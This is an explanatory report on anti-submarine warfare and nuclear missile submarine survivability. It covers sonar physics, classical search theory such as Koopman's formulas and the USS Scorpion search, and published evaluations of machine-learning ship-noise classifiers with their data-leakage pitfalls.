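# Machine learning in anti-submarine warfare and the survivability of nuclear missile submarines

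## What does hunting a submarine involve, and why is it hard?

Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, following and, in war, attacking submarines. Navies do it mainly with sound, because radio and radar waves barely penetrate seawater. Navies and researchers have recently begun to apply machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples or trial and error instead of following rules an engineer wrote. ASW matters beyond navies because several states keep nuclear missiles on submarines and rely on those submarines staying hidden.

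### Attack submarines and missile submarines

Nuclear-powered attack submarines (SSNs) are the main hunters of other submarines. They also attack ships, strike targets on land and gather intelligence. Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carry long-range nuclear missiles that they can launch underwater, and their task on patrol is to stay hidden. Many navies also operate conventional attack submarines, which run on diesel engines and batteries.

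Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, distinguishes tactical from strategic ASW. Tactical ASW protects warships, merchant ships and land targets from attack submarines, and most ASW equipment exists for this purpose. Strategic ASW targets SSBNs. The two missions share many sensors but differ in what counts as success. An escort succeeds if an attack submarine stays away from the convoy, whereas a state hoping to escape nuclear retaliation would have to find nearly every SSBN at sea.

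SSBNs matter this much because they are second-strike forces, meaning they can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Deterrence depends on such weapons, since an enemy that could destroy a whole arsenal at once would have little to fear from it. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall, 2018) traces how submarines took on this role. Early in the Cold War, reconnaissance aircraft and satellites made bombers and land-based missiles much easier to locate. The United States deployed its first SSBNs in 1960, and in 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a study, STRAT-X, of how to keep the arsenal survivable. It covered 124 proposals, including missiles on trucks, railcars and barges. Only two were sea-based, but the one the country eventually developed was the Navy's submarine scheme, which became the Trident missile system. Mendenhall's basic explanation for the submarine's advantage is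 that only sound travels well enough in the ocean for long-range sensing. Mendenhall expects that protection to erode, while Stefanick expects SSBNs to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

American SSBNs patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so an adversary would struggle even to begin a search. Russian and Chinese SSBNs have been easier to detect, and their ports lie close to American allies, so both countries keep them mostly in bastions. These are defended sea areas near home, where aircraft, surface ships, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors can threaten an intruding SSN. Stefanick very roughly estimates that the likely Russian bastions (the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk) cover 3 million square kilometres, and the Chinese ones about the same.

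### The stages of a hunt

A hunt usually starts with search, which means moving a sensor through a much larger area than it can cover at once. The search has to produce an encounter, a period when the submarine is within the sensor's range. The next step is detection, which Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Introduction to passive underwater detection* defines as a yes-or-no decision on whether a source of sound is present in a given direction. A "yes" creates a contact but provides little other information.

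Localisation estimates the contact's position, normally with an area of uncertainty around it. Classification identifies the type of contact, such as a submarine or a fishing boat, and in strategic ASW it also distinguishes an SSBN from an SSN. In practice the two overlap, because operators often get evidence of both position and identity from the same sound.

Tracking combines successive contacts into a track, a running estimate of the target's position and motion. A track needs regular updates from new contacts. If the hunter loses contact for three hours with a submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour, the submarine could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. The last stage is response, which in peacetime may mean following the submarine and in war may mean attacking it. A response needs a track recent and precise enough to direct another sensor or a weapon to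 the submarine.

A single aircraft can carry out almost the whole sequence. According to Stefanick, Chinese maritime patrol aircraft monitor fields of floating sensors, combine the data to estimate the submarine's position, identify it with a magnetic detector and then possibly attack with torpedoes. They use the magnetic detector late in the sequence because its range is only about a kilometre.

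Hunters can sometimes avoid a long search by waiting near a submarine's port and trailing it from there, as American attack submarines did with Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. But the waiting submarine has to stay where the other side can most easily concentrate its own sensors.

### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar means listening for the sound a target makes. A submarine's sound comes from its machinery, its propellers and the flow of water over its hull. Because the listener emits nothing, the target gets no warning.

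A single hydrophone, or underwater microphone, picks up sound from all around. An array of hydrophones can separate directions. Sound from any one direction reaches the hydrophones at slightly different times, so a processor can delay each signal by the right amount and add them together. Sound from the chosen direction then reinforces itself, while noise from elsewhere partly cancels. Low-frequency sound has long waves (15 metres at 100 hertz), so an array has to be long to separate directions well. Three kinds of equipment recur in ASW:

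- **Towed arrays** are lines of hydrophones that a ship or submarine pulls behind it, at some distance from its own noise.
- **Seabed arrays** stay in one place and can be very long. The American SOSUS network is the best-known example.
- **Sonobuoys** are floating sonar sensors, usually dropped from aircraft. They can cover a new area quickly, but the aircraft has to stay near enough to collect their signals.

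An array usually gives the direction of a sound but not the distance to its source. The loudness of the arriving sound is not enough to work out the distance, because a quiet submarine nearby can sound as loud as a noisy one far away, and the hunter seldom knows how loud the target is at its source. To get a distance, the hunter can take bearings from several places and see where they cross. That requires either several sensors that communicate with one another or one sensor that manoeuvres. With a single sensor, the target's movement between bearings complicates the calculation.

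Active sonar sends out sound and picks up its echo. The delay gives the target's distance directly. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo that returns after eight seconds comes from six kilometres away. Active sonar also works against a silent target. However, the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, and the target can generally hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the target. More power does not always help, because echoes from the surface, the seabed and small scatterers in the water, together called reverberation, grow along with the echo from the submarine.

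Multistatic sonar reduces the exposure by separating the source from the receivers, so that only the source reveals its position. TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines* reports that the manufacturer Ultra Maritime paired an active sonobuoy with a separate passive array at a US Navy exercise in 2026.

### The sonar equation

Engineers estimate whether a sensor can detect a target with a piece of bookkeeping called the sonar equation. In words, the target's sound, after its losses on the way, must exceed the remaining noise by a set margin. Coppens and Sanders (1976), in *An introduction to the sonar equations with applications*, teach a passive version that comes to this:

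SL − TL ≥ NL − AG + DT

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the target, expressed as if measured one metre away.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens between that point and the receiver, through spreading, absorption, scattering and leakage into the seabed.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise at the receiver, including noise from the hunter's own vessel.
- AG, the array gain, is how much of that noise the array removes by favouring one direction.
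- DT, the detection threshold, is the margin needed for a chosen chance of detection at a chosen rate of false alarms.

All the terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. So an array gain of 20 decibels means the array lets in only 1% of the surrounding noise.

Coppens and Sanders consider a conventional submarine moving near the surface at 4 knots in a moderate sea, with a listener monitoring sound at 1,000 hertz. The source level is 120 decibels, the noise 62, the array gain 20 and the threshold 0. The sound can therefore lose up to 120 − 62 + 20 − 0 = 78 decibels and still be detectable.

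Converting that allowance into a distance requires a model of how sound spreads. In this model, sound spreads in all directions for the first 1.3 kilometres and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Beyond that, a layer of water near the surface traps the sound, which then loses about 3 decibels per doubling, plus some from leakage and absorption. (Such layers form because the speed of sound varies with temperature, salinity and depth.) The loss reaches the 78-decibel allowance at about 17 kilometres. Without the array, the allowance falls to 58 decibels and the range to 800 metres.

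The levels in this example are decades old and do not describe a modern SSBN, but they illustrate the effect of quieting. If the submarine were 10 decibels quieter, the formula would give a detection range of a little under 4 kilometres instead of 17. Raising the background noise by 10 decibels would have the same effect.

Signal processing can recover very faint sound if the listener knows what to look for. *Sonar Equation Example*, from the educational site DOSITS, describes a climate research project that sent low-frequency signals from California to a receiver 3,000 kilometres away near Hawaii. The signals arrived about as loud as the background noise, and processing improved the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly 46 decibels. The researchers had designed the signal themselves, which submarine hunters cannot do. For a completely unknown signal, the best procedure that Coppens and Sanders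 give is to add up the energy in a band of frequencies over time, but listening ten times as long lowers the detection threshold by only 5 decibels.

### Missed detections and false alarms

Noise in the sea fluctuates, so it is sometimes loud enough to resemble a submarine, and a submarine's sound is sometimes weak enough to pass for noise. Wherever the operator sets the detection threshold, the system can miss a target that is present (a missed detection) or report one that is not (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms, so the operator must choose how much of each to accept.

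False alarms add up quickly because a sonar system makes so many decisions. Coppens and Sanders point out that with ten frequency filters, each checked once a second, a false-alarm probability of 1% produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Stefanick estimates that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of such decisions an hour. At a million an hour, one false alarm in ten thousand decisions would mean 100 false contacts every hour. Each one takes time to investigate, and several in a row can look like the track of a moving vessel. Navies therefore have to run their detectors below the sensitivity the equipment allows and accept missing some weak signals.

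Specialists plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic, a curve of the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm. Changing the threshold only moves the operator along the curve. A better curve requires a stronger signal, less noise, a better array, longer listening or better processing. The same statistics explain why detection range is not a sharp boundary, since the amount by which the signal exceeds the required level varies. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) therefore uses a statistical model of the noise to convert that excess into a probability of detection for a single sensor.

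### Quieter submarines and a noisier ocean

Builders have made submarines quieter by isolating the machinery from the hull and improving the propellers. Shipping has also made parts of the ocean louder. Stefanick cites a recent rise of about 10 decibels per decade in the Barents Sea, one of Russia's bastions. He judges that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines and that better signal processing generally cannot make up the difference. Once a submarine is much quieter than the background noise, quieting it further makes little practical difference.

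Local conditions can matter more than any of this. Stefanick reproduces estimates by the Chinese researchers Jingyi Wang and colleagues (2021) of how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines around the Miyako Strait, an exit to the Pacific about 250 kilometres wide. "Broadband" detection uses noise across a wide range of frequencies, and "narrowband" detection uses individual tones, such as those from rotating machinery.

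| Sensor | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed array | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Towed array | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

These results come from a model, not from measurements at sea. Values within a single cell differ by as much as fifteenfold because noise and transmission loss are uncertain and vary. Speed also makes a large difference, which favours SSBNs because they can patrol slowly.

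In February 2009, two SSBNs, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided under water in the Atlantic, showing how short detection ranges can become. The head of the Royal Navy said they had touched at very low speed and nobody was hurt, according to The Irish Times' *Two nuclear-armed subs collide in Atlantic*. French officials said the crews did not know what had happened, according to AFP's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* (2009), and Defence Minister Hervé Morin said such submarines "make less noise than a shrimp". SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported that he also denied either boat had been shadowing the other.

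Morin had an obvious interest in stressing how quiet the submarines were, and officials did not say publicly at the time what the sonar operators had heard. Still, Stefanick counts the accident, along with a 1992 collision between a Russian and an American attack submarine off Murmansk, among the signs that nuclear submarines have long been very hard for other submarines to detect. The 2009 accident involved two slow submarines, neither of which was hunting, and it is weaker evidence about how well large seabed arrays or active sonar can detect submarines.

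### Two kinds of machine learning

Hunters use machine learning in two main forms. One is the classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers train it on labelled recordings of, for example, cargo ships, whales and submarines, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then test it on recordings that they held back. A classifier typically gives each category a score, so somebody still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm and trade off misses against false alarms. If the water or the vessels differ from those in the training recordings, its accuracy may fall, and engineers may need to retrain it on new data. Fast retraining was a selling point of the sonar system that Lockheed Martin and the US Navy demonstrated at the RIMPAC exercise in summer 2026, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter*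 (2026).

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. It suits sequences of decisions, such as where an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) should go next or where an aircraft should drop its next sonobuoy. The designers build a simulated sea with a simulated submarine and score the program's performance, for example by adding points for a detection and deducting them for time spent. Over many simulated hunts, the program adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is therefore fitted to that simulation and scoring system, including the designers' assumptions about how the submarine behaves.

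## How is a submarine search planned without machine learning?

Navies have planned submarine searches mathematically since the Second World War. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician working for the US Navy, studied how to find hostile submarines efficiently and set out the theory in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. Lawrence Stone and Alan Washburn later helped extend it to targets that move during the search. None of these methods requires machine learning, and a planner that does is worth using only if it outperforms them.

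### Sweep width and exhaustive search

Koopman condensed a sensor's performance into one number, its sweep width. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to Koopman's work for rescue planners, derives it from a curve showing how the probability that a passing sensor detects a target changes with the target's distance to the side. Sweep width is the area under that curve. A sensor that detects every target within 5 kilometres on either side, and none beyond, has a sweep width of 10 kilometres. So does a sensor that detects half the targets within 10 kilometres on either side, and none beyond. Sweep width also depends on the target and the conditions, so the same sonar has a smaller sweep width against a quieter submarine.

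A sensor with sweep width w, moving at speed v for time t, sweeps an area of wvt. For example, a hunter with a sweep width of 10 kilometres and a speed of 20 kilometres per hour sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. It can cover a box of 10,000 square kilometres in 50 hours by travelling up and down in parallel lanes. If a submarine lies still somewhere in the box and the sensor never misses within its strip, the probability of detection rises linearly, to 50% after 25 hours and 100% after 50.

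Searching in neat lanes helps less when sonar misses some targets, as real sonar does. The U.S. Coast Guard guide compares sensors with equal sweep widths and the same search effort. In a search where a perfect sensor is certain to find the target, a sensor that detects half the targets over twice the distance finds it 75% of the time, and one that detects a quarter of the targets over four times the distance finds it 68% of the time.

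### Random search for a moving submarine

A moving submarine can enter water that the hunter has already searched, so even a hunter with a perfect sensor can cover the whole search area and miss it. Koopman's random-search formula describes a search in which the hunter learns nothing useful from earlier failures about where to look next.

To derive it, divide the search into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of wvt/n, so its chance of finding the submarine is wvt/(nA), where A is the area of the box. If the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − wvt/(nA)) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, this approaches exp(−wvt/A), which gives the probability of detection:

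P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

In the example, each hour's search covers 2% of the box. The probability of missing the submarine for 50 hours in a row is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, close to the formula's 37%.

| Hours of search | Exhaustive search, stationary target | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 39% |
| 50 | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% |
| 150 | 100% | 95% |
| 230 | 100% | 99% |

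Raising the probability of finding the submarine by the last few percentage points takes a disproportionate amount of searching. Stefanick concludes from the same formula that searching for SSBNs is "an irreducibly random process", even when the submarines don't try to evade.

The derivation assumes a stationary target and a hunter that moves at random, but random movement by the target has much the same effect. In that case v should be the average relative speed, which is only about 6% higher than the hunter's speed if the submarine moves in random directions at half that speed. *Effects of the Response Process in Search Models with False Detections* (Kronz, 1971) treats random search as a lower bound on the probability of detection and exhaustive search as an upper bound, with many real searches closer to the lower bound. The two bounds differ by at most 37 percentage points. The lower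 bound holds only while the target cannot evade the sensor.

### Updating a probability map

Hunters seldom think a submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the search area. Bayesian search divides the area into cells and gives each one a probability of containing the submarine, based on the available evidence. When a search of one cell finds nothing, that cell's probability falls and the probabilities of the others rise.

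In a simple example, the submarine is in one of three cells, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and searching the cell that contains it has a 60% chance of finding it. The hunter searches cell 1 and finds nothing. If the submarine is there, the search had a 40% chance of missing it, so the value for cell 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The three values add up to 0.7, so the hunter divides each by 0.7 to get probabilities that add up to 1.

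| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After a failed look in cell 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| After a failed look in cell 2 as well | 38% | 23% | 38% |

The probability that the submarine was in cell 2 rose although nobody had looked there, and cell 2 became the best place for the second look. Looking once in each of cells 1 and 2 has a 48% chance of finding the submarine, compared with 42% for looking twice in cell 1.

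Koopman solved the version in which the hunter can divide search time as finely as desired. The hunter searches the most likely cell until its probability falls to that of the next most likely, then divides the effort so that the two probabilities fall together, and adds further cells in the same way. If each of the three cells were as large as the earlier box, and the same sensor searched them according to the random-search formula, the hunter would spend about 26 hours in cell 1, then 41 hours split equally between cells 1 and 2, before starting on cell 3. Kronz notes that for a stationary target, planning each instalment of effort from the updated map, without looking further ahead, gives the best plan for the whole search.

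The accuracy of the update depends on how well the hunter has estimated the sensor's chance of detection. If the true chance in the example were 20% instead of 60%, cell 1 would still hold 44% of the probability after the first failure and would remain the best place to look. A hunter who overestimated the sensor would leave cell 1 too early. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* addresses this by treating sweep width as another unknown, so that each failure changes the estimates of both the target's position and the sensor's performance.

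### The search for USS Scorpion

The US Navy used these methods in 1968 to find USS Scorpion, an SSN that sank in the Atlantic. Underwater listening systems had recorded an explosion followed by crushing sounds. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy combined the recordings with the submarine's presumed track and speed to choose a search area about 400 miles southwest of the Azores.

Experts then proposed nine scenarios for the loss and weighted each by its credibility. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpions* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes how analysts simulated the scenarios many times and used the results to map the probability that the wreck lay in each cell of the search area. During the search, analysts on the ship regularly calculated how thoroughly each cell had been searched and updated the map. The wreck was found within 260 yards of the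 most probable cell on the original map.

The map for the Scorpion search was very good, but the search lasted until October. In *Search Theory* (2017), an INFORMS profile of him, Stone recalls that the sonar was poor and the team had trouble navigating the sled that carried the sensors. Only the camera worked well, and its short range gave it a small sweep width, so the search was slow despite the good map. Even so, Scorpion was an unusually favourable case compared with an SSBN on patrol, because the wreck lay still and the Navy had a recording of its loss.

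The weights were judgements rather than measured frequencies, and Koopman objected to using subjective probabilities this way. Stone replied that the theory is hard to apply without them. A planner with enough past cases to measure the frequencies would rarely face so uncertain a search. But Koopman's objection does point to a risk, because if the map assigns a high probability to the wrong area, the hunter will search there first.

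### Planning for movement

Once the target can move, always searching the best place to look now may no longer give the best overall plan. It might be better to search another cell first because a submarine that left it would be hard to find later.

In the 1970s, Stone's colleague Scott Brown found a way to calculate the best plan. The planner divides the search period into steps and starts with a provisional plan. For the first step, the planner works out where the submarine would probably be if the searches in all the other steps failed, then allocates that step's effort as though the submarine were stationary. The planner does the same for each later step, then repeats the process from the first step. Brown proved that the plan converges on the best one. It usually gets close within a few passes, and Washburn added a way to calculate how far from the best plan it could still be. Stone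 extended the results to other descriptions of time, space and detection.

The US Navy used a variation of this method for patrol aircraft in the Pacific. After the fixed SOSUS arrays detected a Soviet missile submarine, an aircraft would drop sonobuoys to find it again. For a time, some crews used computer-made plans and others used manual ones, and Stone recalls that the probability of detection was about twice as high with the computer. This is a developer's account of an operational comparison, and the crews may have differed in other ways. Even so, it suggests that a learned planner's advantage over manual plans could come from computation in general rather than from learning.

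Brown's method assumes the hunter can divide search effort freely and move it anywhere at the next step. An aircraft comes close to this freedom, but a submarine or UUV has to travel between cells, and its best route is much harder to calculate. Researchers now use machine learning to train policies for this kind of problem. *Optimal Search for Moving Targets* (Stone, Royset and Washburn, 2016) covers earlier progress on it, though the book's main results assume that the target does not react to the search.

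### Time lost to false contacts

The formulas so far count only time spent searching, but false alarms can also take up a great deal of time at sea. Forrest (1975), in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, observes that search theory often ignores them, in effect assuming that they take little time. Dobbie (1974), in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, lists wrecks, seamounts, whales and decoys among the possible causes of false alarms in active sonar, along with random fluctuations in the equipment and the water. A hunter can identify a wreck, mark it and ignore it afterwards, but random fluctuations keep producing new contacts.

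Suppose the hunter in the original example gets one false contact for every five hours of searching, and each takes two and a half hours to investigate. Each hour of searching then leads to an average of half an hour of investigation, so the total time needed for a 95% chance of detection rises from 150 hours to 225.

Making the detector more sensitive can make this worse. If a lower threshold widened the sweep width from 10 to 12 kilometres but produced a false contact every two hours, the hunter would need only 125 hours of actual searching, but about 281 hours once investigations were included. A designer who considers only the detector might prefer this setting even though it makes the whole search slower. In *Search Detection and Subsequent Action* (1971), the operations researcher Stephen Pollock criticised the habit of modelling search, detection and the resulting action separately.

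The hunter also has to decide when to investigate a contact. Kronz summarises a model by Stone and James Stanshine in which the search stops during each investigation. If the hunter cannot break off an investigation, it is best to check every contact immediately. Stone and Stanshine also proved that no single plan gives the highest chance of success at every deadline, so a hunter with ten hours may need a different plan from a hunter with a hundred.

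### When the other side is searching too

The longer an SSN searches a bastion, the more likely it is to come within range of the defender's sensors. Stefanick models this as two simultaneous random searches, using a result that Koopman derived for one searcher with two sensors and called "forestalling".

If the hunter detects the SSBN at an average rate of *a* per hour, and the defender detects the hunter at a rate of *b* per hour, the probability that the hunter succeeds first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In the example, *a* is *wv*/*A*, or 0.02 per hour. If the defender's sensors gave a rate of 0.06, the hunter would have a 25% chance of detecting the SSBN first. Searching for longer would not raise the chance above 25%, whereas the ordinary formula gives 95% after 150 hours. Doubling the hunter's sweep width would raise the chance to 40%, but the defender could bring it back to 25% by doubling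 its own detection rate.

This covers only the first detection. A hunter might still escape or keep searching after the defender detects it, and a hunter that finds an SSBN still has to follow it.

### Which quantities machine learning could change

Sweep width is the most obvious thing to improve, because a better detector could pick out weaker signals at the same rate of false alarms. In the previous section's example, an improvement of 3 decibels would extend the sonar's detection range from about 17 kilometres to roughly 23. If sweep width grew in proportion, search times would fall by about a quarter. But software cannot make the submarine louder, quieten the sea or change how sound travels through it.

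A classifier that recognised whales and wrecks quickly would leave more time for searching. In the false-contact example, halving the time per investigation would cut the 225 hours to about 187, with no change in the sensor's range.

Software does little to increase the speed of a single search vehicle, which depends on its engines and on how much noise from its own movement it can tolerate. But autonomy could make it cheaper to use many vehicles at once, and ten vehicles searching independently sweep ten times the area of one.

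Better route planning can shorten a search only so much. When the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area and does not react, no route can beat exhaustive search, which reaches a 95% chance of detection in about 48 hours, compared with 150 for random search. The saving is smaller if the target moves. Larger gains require information that narrows down where the submarine is, and machine learning could help by combining sonar reports, ocean data and past patrols into a better map of its likely location. The defender largely chooses the area that must be searched. The likely Russian bastions together are about 300 times the size of the box in the example, so without a cue a single searcher would need about 300 times as long.

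## How much does machine learning improve detection and recognition by sonar?

A better detector would increase a sonar's sweep width, and a better classifier would reduce the time that hunters spend on false contacts. Most public research is about classifiers, and it uses recordings of merchant ships because navies keep their submarine recordings secret. In the more careful recent tests, neural networks choosing among four or five ship types correctly classify ships absent from their training data about 60–70% of the time. Published scores above 95% are common, but many come from tests that used clips of the same ship, or even of the same recording, for both training and testing.

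### From hydrophone to label

A hydrophone turns changes in water pressure into a voltage, which a computer samples thousands of times a second. If the hydrophone is part of an array, the computer then delays and adds the array's signals to separate sounds by direction, which is called beamforming. Most public recordings come from single hydrophones, so studies that use these recordings skip beamforming.

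The computer then makes a spectrogram, a picture of how much sound there is at each frequency over time. It cuts the signal into short overlapping windows and calculates the energy at each frequency in each one. Each window becomes one column of the picture. A steady tone from a pump or generator shows up as a horizontal line, while the noise of bubbles and flowing water spreads over many frequencies.

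A propeller produces a tone at the rate its blades pass a given point, so a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a tone at 10 hertz. Bubbles collapsing at the blades also make a hiss that rises and falls at the same rate. Sonar analysts have two standard displays for these effects, LOFAR, which shows tones as lines over time, and DEMON, which measures the rhythm of the hiss. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) notes that analysts can work out a vessel's speed and number of propeller shafts from these lines, but that the method is brittle. A vessel approaching at 5 metres per second raises a 300-hertz tone by about 1 hertz, which is enough to upset a comparison with a stored pattern. Weak tones also take a long time to detect against the noise.

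Longer windows can separate tones that are closer together, but they blur rapid changes. One version of *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 512 samples from recordings with 20,000 samples per second. Each window lasts about a fortieth of a second, so the picture cannot separate tones less than about 39 hertz apart, and machinery tones at 50 and 60 hertz would merge. A one-second window can separate tones 1 hertz apart but blurs changes that take less than a second. Tyagi's network applies filters of four lengths, from 16 milliseconds to a second, to the raw signal, so it isn't limited to one window length.

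Once the sound has been converted into a picture, engineers can use networks designed for photographs. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, each responding to a simple pattern such as a short line. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives each category a score. Hashemi and colleagues started with networks that others had trained on photographs, added two layers, and trained the networks further on ship spectrograms.

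Engineers can check roughly which frequencies a network depends on. Soti, Sone and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026). The network relied most on very low frequencies to identify passenger ships, on somewhat higher ones for tugs, and on a broad range for tankers.

### The public recordings

Two collections of sound recordings dominate the research. ShipsEar contains about three hours of sound from 90 recording sessions near the port of Vigo in Spain. DeepShip contains 47 hours from 265 ships in the Strait of Georgia, on Canada's Pacific coast. A comparison in *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that much larger collections have appeared recently.

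| Collection | Year | Hours | Vessel types | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | 2016 | 3 | 11 | Vigo, Spain |
| DeepShip | 2021 | 47 | 4 (cargo, passenger, tanker, tug) | Strait of Georgia, Canada |
| Oceanship | 2024 | 121 | 15 | Canada |
| IARA | 2025 | 130 | 34 | Santos Basin, Brazil |
| UniqueShip | 2026 | 3,437 | 11 | Strait of Georgia, Canada |
| ONCship | 2026 | 4,521 | 22 | Western Canada |

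All the Canadian collections use hydrophones run by Ocean Networks Canada, an ocean observatory. Most of their labels come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. DeepShip and UniqueShip include only recordings of ships within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone. A submerged submarine does not broadcast its identity, and a hunter would want to detect it from much farther away.

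Researchers usually cut the recordings into short clips. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026), a study that adapts speech-recognition models to ship noise, uses five-second clips, with more than 30,000 from DeepShip and 2,223 from ShipsEar, or about 25 per ShipsEar recording session. Clips from one session have the same ship, the same microphone and nearly the same background, so they are far more alike than clips from separate encounters.

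### Unfamiliar ships

If researchers shuffle all the clips and hold back a random tenth for testing, most test clips will have close neighbours in the training set. This is called data leakage, and it lets a network score well by recognising individual ships or recordings without having learned what tankers have in common.

Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect of dividing recordings at random by training the same kind of network twice on each collection, once with a random division and once with all of each ship's recordings in a single part. They also kept background recordings from the same day together. One of the collections they tested was VTUAD, a smaller set from the same Canadian waters.

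| Collection | Accuracy, random division | Accuracy, unfamiliar ships | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 69–71% | 58–59% | about 25% |
| VTUAD | 82–89% | 35–42% | about 20% |
| UniqueShip (five categories) | 78–83% | 62–67% | 20% |

The ranges cover two kinds of spectrogram. Accuracy may fall so much on VTUAD partly because the version tested has only five tankers and nine passenger ships, so setting some aside for testing leaves the network very few to learn from. The tested version of UniqueShip has 233 tankers and 112 passenger ships, but accuracy there still falls by about 16 points.

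Soti and colleagues' small network scored 99.1% on ShipsEar's usual division into training and test clips, but the processed files no longer showed which recording each clip came from, so they could not rule out leakage between the training and test clips. They then used DeepShip, keeping each recording in only one part. Their best test F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels in one number with 1 as a perfect score, was 0.72, compared with 0.99 on ShipsEar. This test was still easier than one with unfamiliar ships, because DeepShip has 609 recordings of 265 ships and the same ship could appear in both parts.

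They also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95.13% on DeepShip. Their version of the network labelled 99.47% of its training clips correctly but only 62.13% of the clips held back for testing. The original paper leaves out some details of the method, so the cause of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect memorisation to produce near-perfect training scores and much lower test scores.

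Larger networks did not solve this. When Soti and colleagues tested two networks on recordings that neither had trained on, the one with 11 million parameters scored lower than the one with 157,000. Deep networks had only a small advantage over older statistical classifiers, which use the average level and variability of each frequency. On the same four kinds of input from the DeepShip dataset, the older classifiers had F1 scores of 0.66–0.70 and the small network 0.67–0.72.

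More varied data improves accuracy, but slowly. In the experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, and doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one. If each doubling of ships kept adding the same amount, going from 67% to 90% would take more than nine doublings, or about two million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleet. Future gains will probably have to come from something other than collecting more recordings of the same kind.

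One option is to train first on unlabelled sound. Cao and colleagues had a network learn general patterns from thousands of hours of underwater and everyday audio, then froze it and trained only a simple final layer on DeepShip's four categories. It scored 62.45%, a more credible result than many higher ones because they had left the stations that supplied DeepShip out of the earlier training. The benefit of the underwater audio varied with the measure and the test collection.

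### Recognising the same vessel again

A navy may care more about whether it has encountered a particular vessel before than about the vessel's type. Tyagi tested whether a network could recognize individual ships, using 40 from the Brazilian IARA collection that were not in its training data. For each of 96 recordings, the network ranked a library of 98 recordings by similarity. Recordings of the same ship came from separate passages, so the network could not succeed by matching two pieces of one recording.

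The network ranked the correct ship first 25% of the time, whereas random guessing would get only a few per cent. An automated version of the older method, which compares machinery tones, was right 26% of the time, and combining the two raised the figure to 35%. Tyagi concludes that the results support giving an analyst a shortlist but not relying on the system to identify ships.

Before the test, Tyagi removed duplicate recordings of the same passage, some of which the collection listed under separate numbers. Leaving them in would have raised the apparent success rate by 16–21 percentage points, more than the difference between any two methods in the study.

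Cao and colleagues report a higher figure. Their networks identified the correct ship just over 53% of the time and included it in their top five answers nearly 69% of the time. But they chose from a fixed list of ships from their training data, which is easier than matching unfamiliar ships, and they could not answer "none of these".

This task could be more relevant to strategic ASW than sorting ships by type. Stefanick lists only 11 Russian SSBNs of the Delta IV, Borei and Borei-A classes, so a hunter would have few vessels to learn. The difficulty would be getting several good recordings of each, at various speeds and in various conditions.

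### New places and seasons

A hydrophone records a vessel's sound after the water between them has altered it. Some frequencies fade faster than others, and echoes from the surface and seabed can strengthen or cancel particular tones. *UA-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for audio models, explains that real recordings combine the source and the effects of its path, and that researchers cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. A network trained on such recordings may therefore learn features of a particular path through the water and treat them as features of a ship.

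Seasons matter for the same reason. Summer sun warms the upper ocean and changes how the speed of sound varies with depth, which bends sound along new paths. Wind, rain, animals and shipping also change the background noise. A classifier trained on one hydrophone in summer may encounter an unfamiliar combination of vessel, path and noise in winter, even with the same equipment.

Equipment adds another problem. In Tyagi's tests on ShipsEar, the network could score recordings of the same ship as less alike than recordings of two different ships, because differences in recording channel and operating conditions were mixed up with the ship's identity. Extra training on recordings from a second group of hydrophones made the network better at recognising the ships in those recordings, but no better at recognising new ones.

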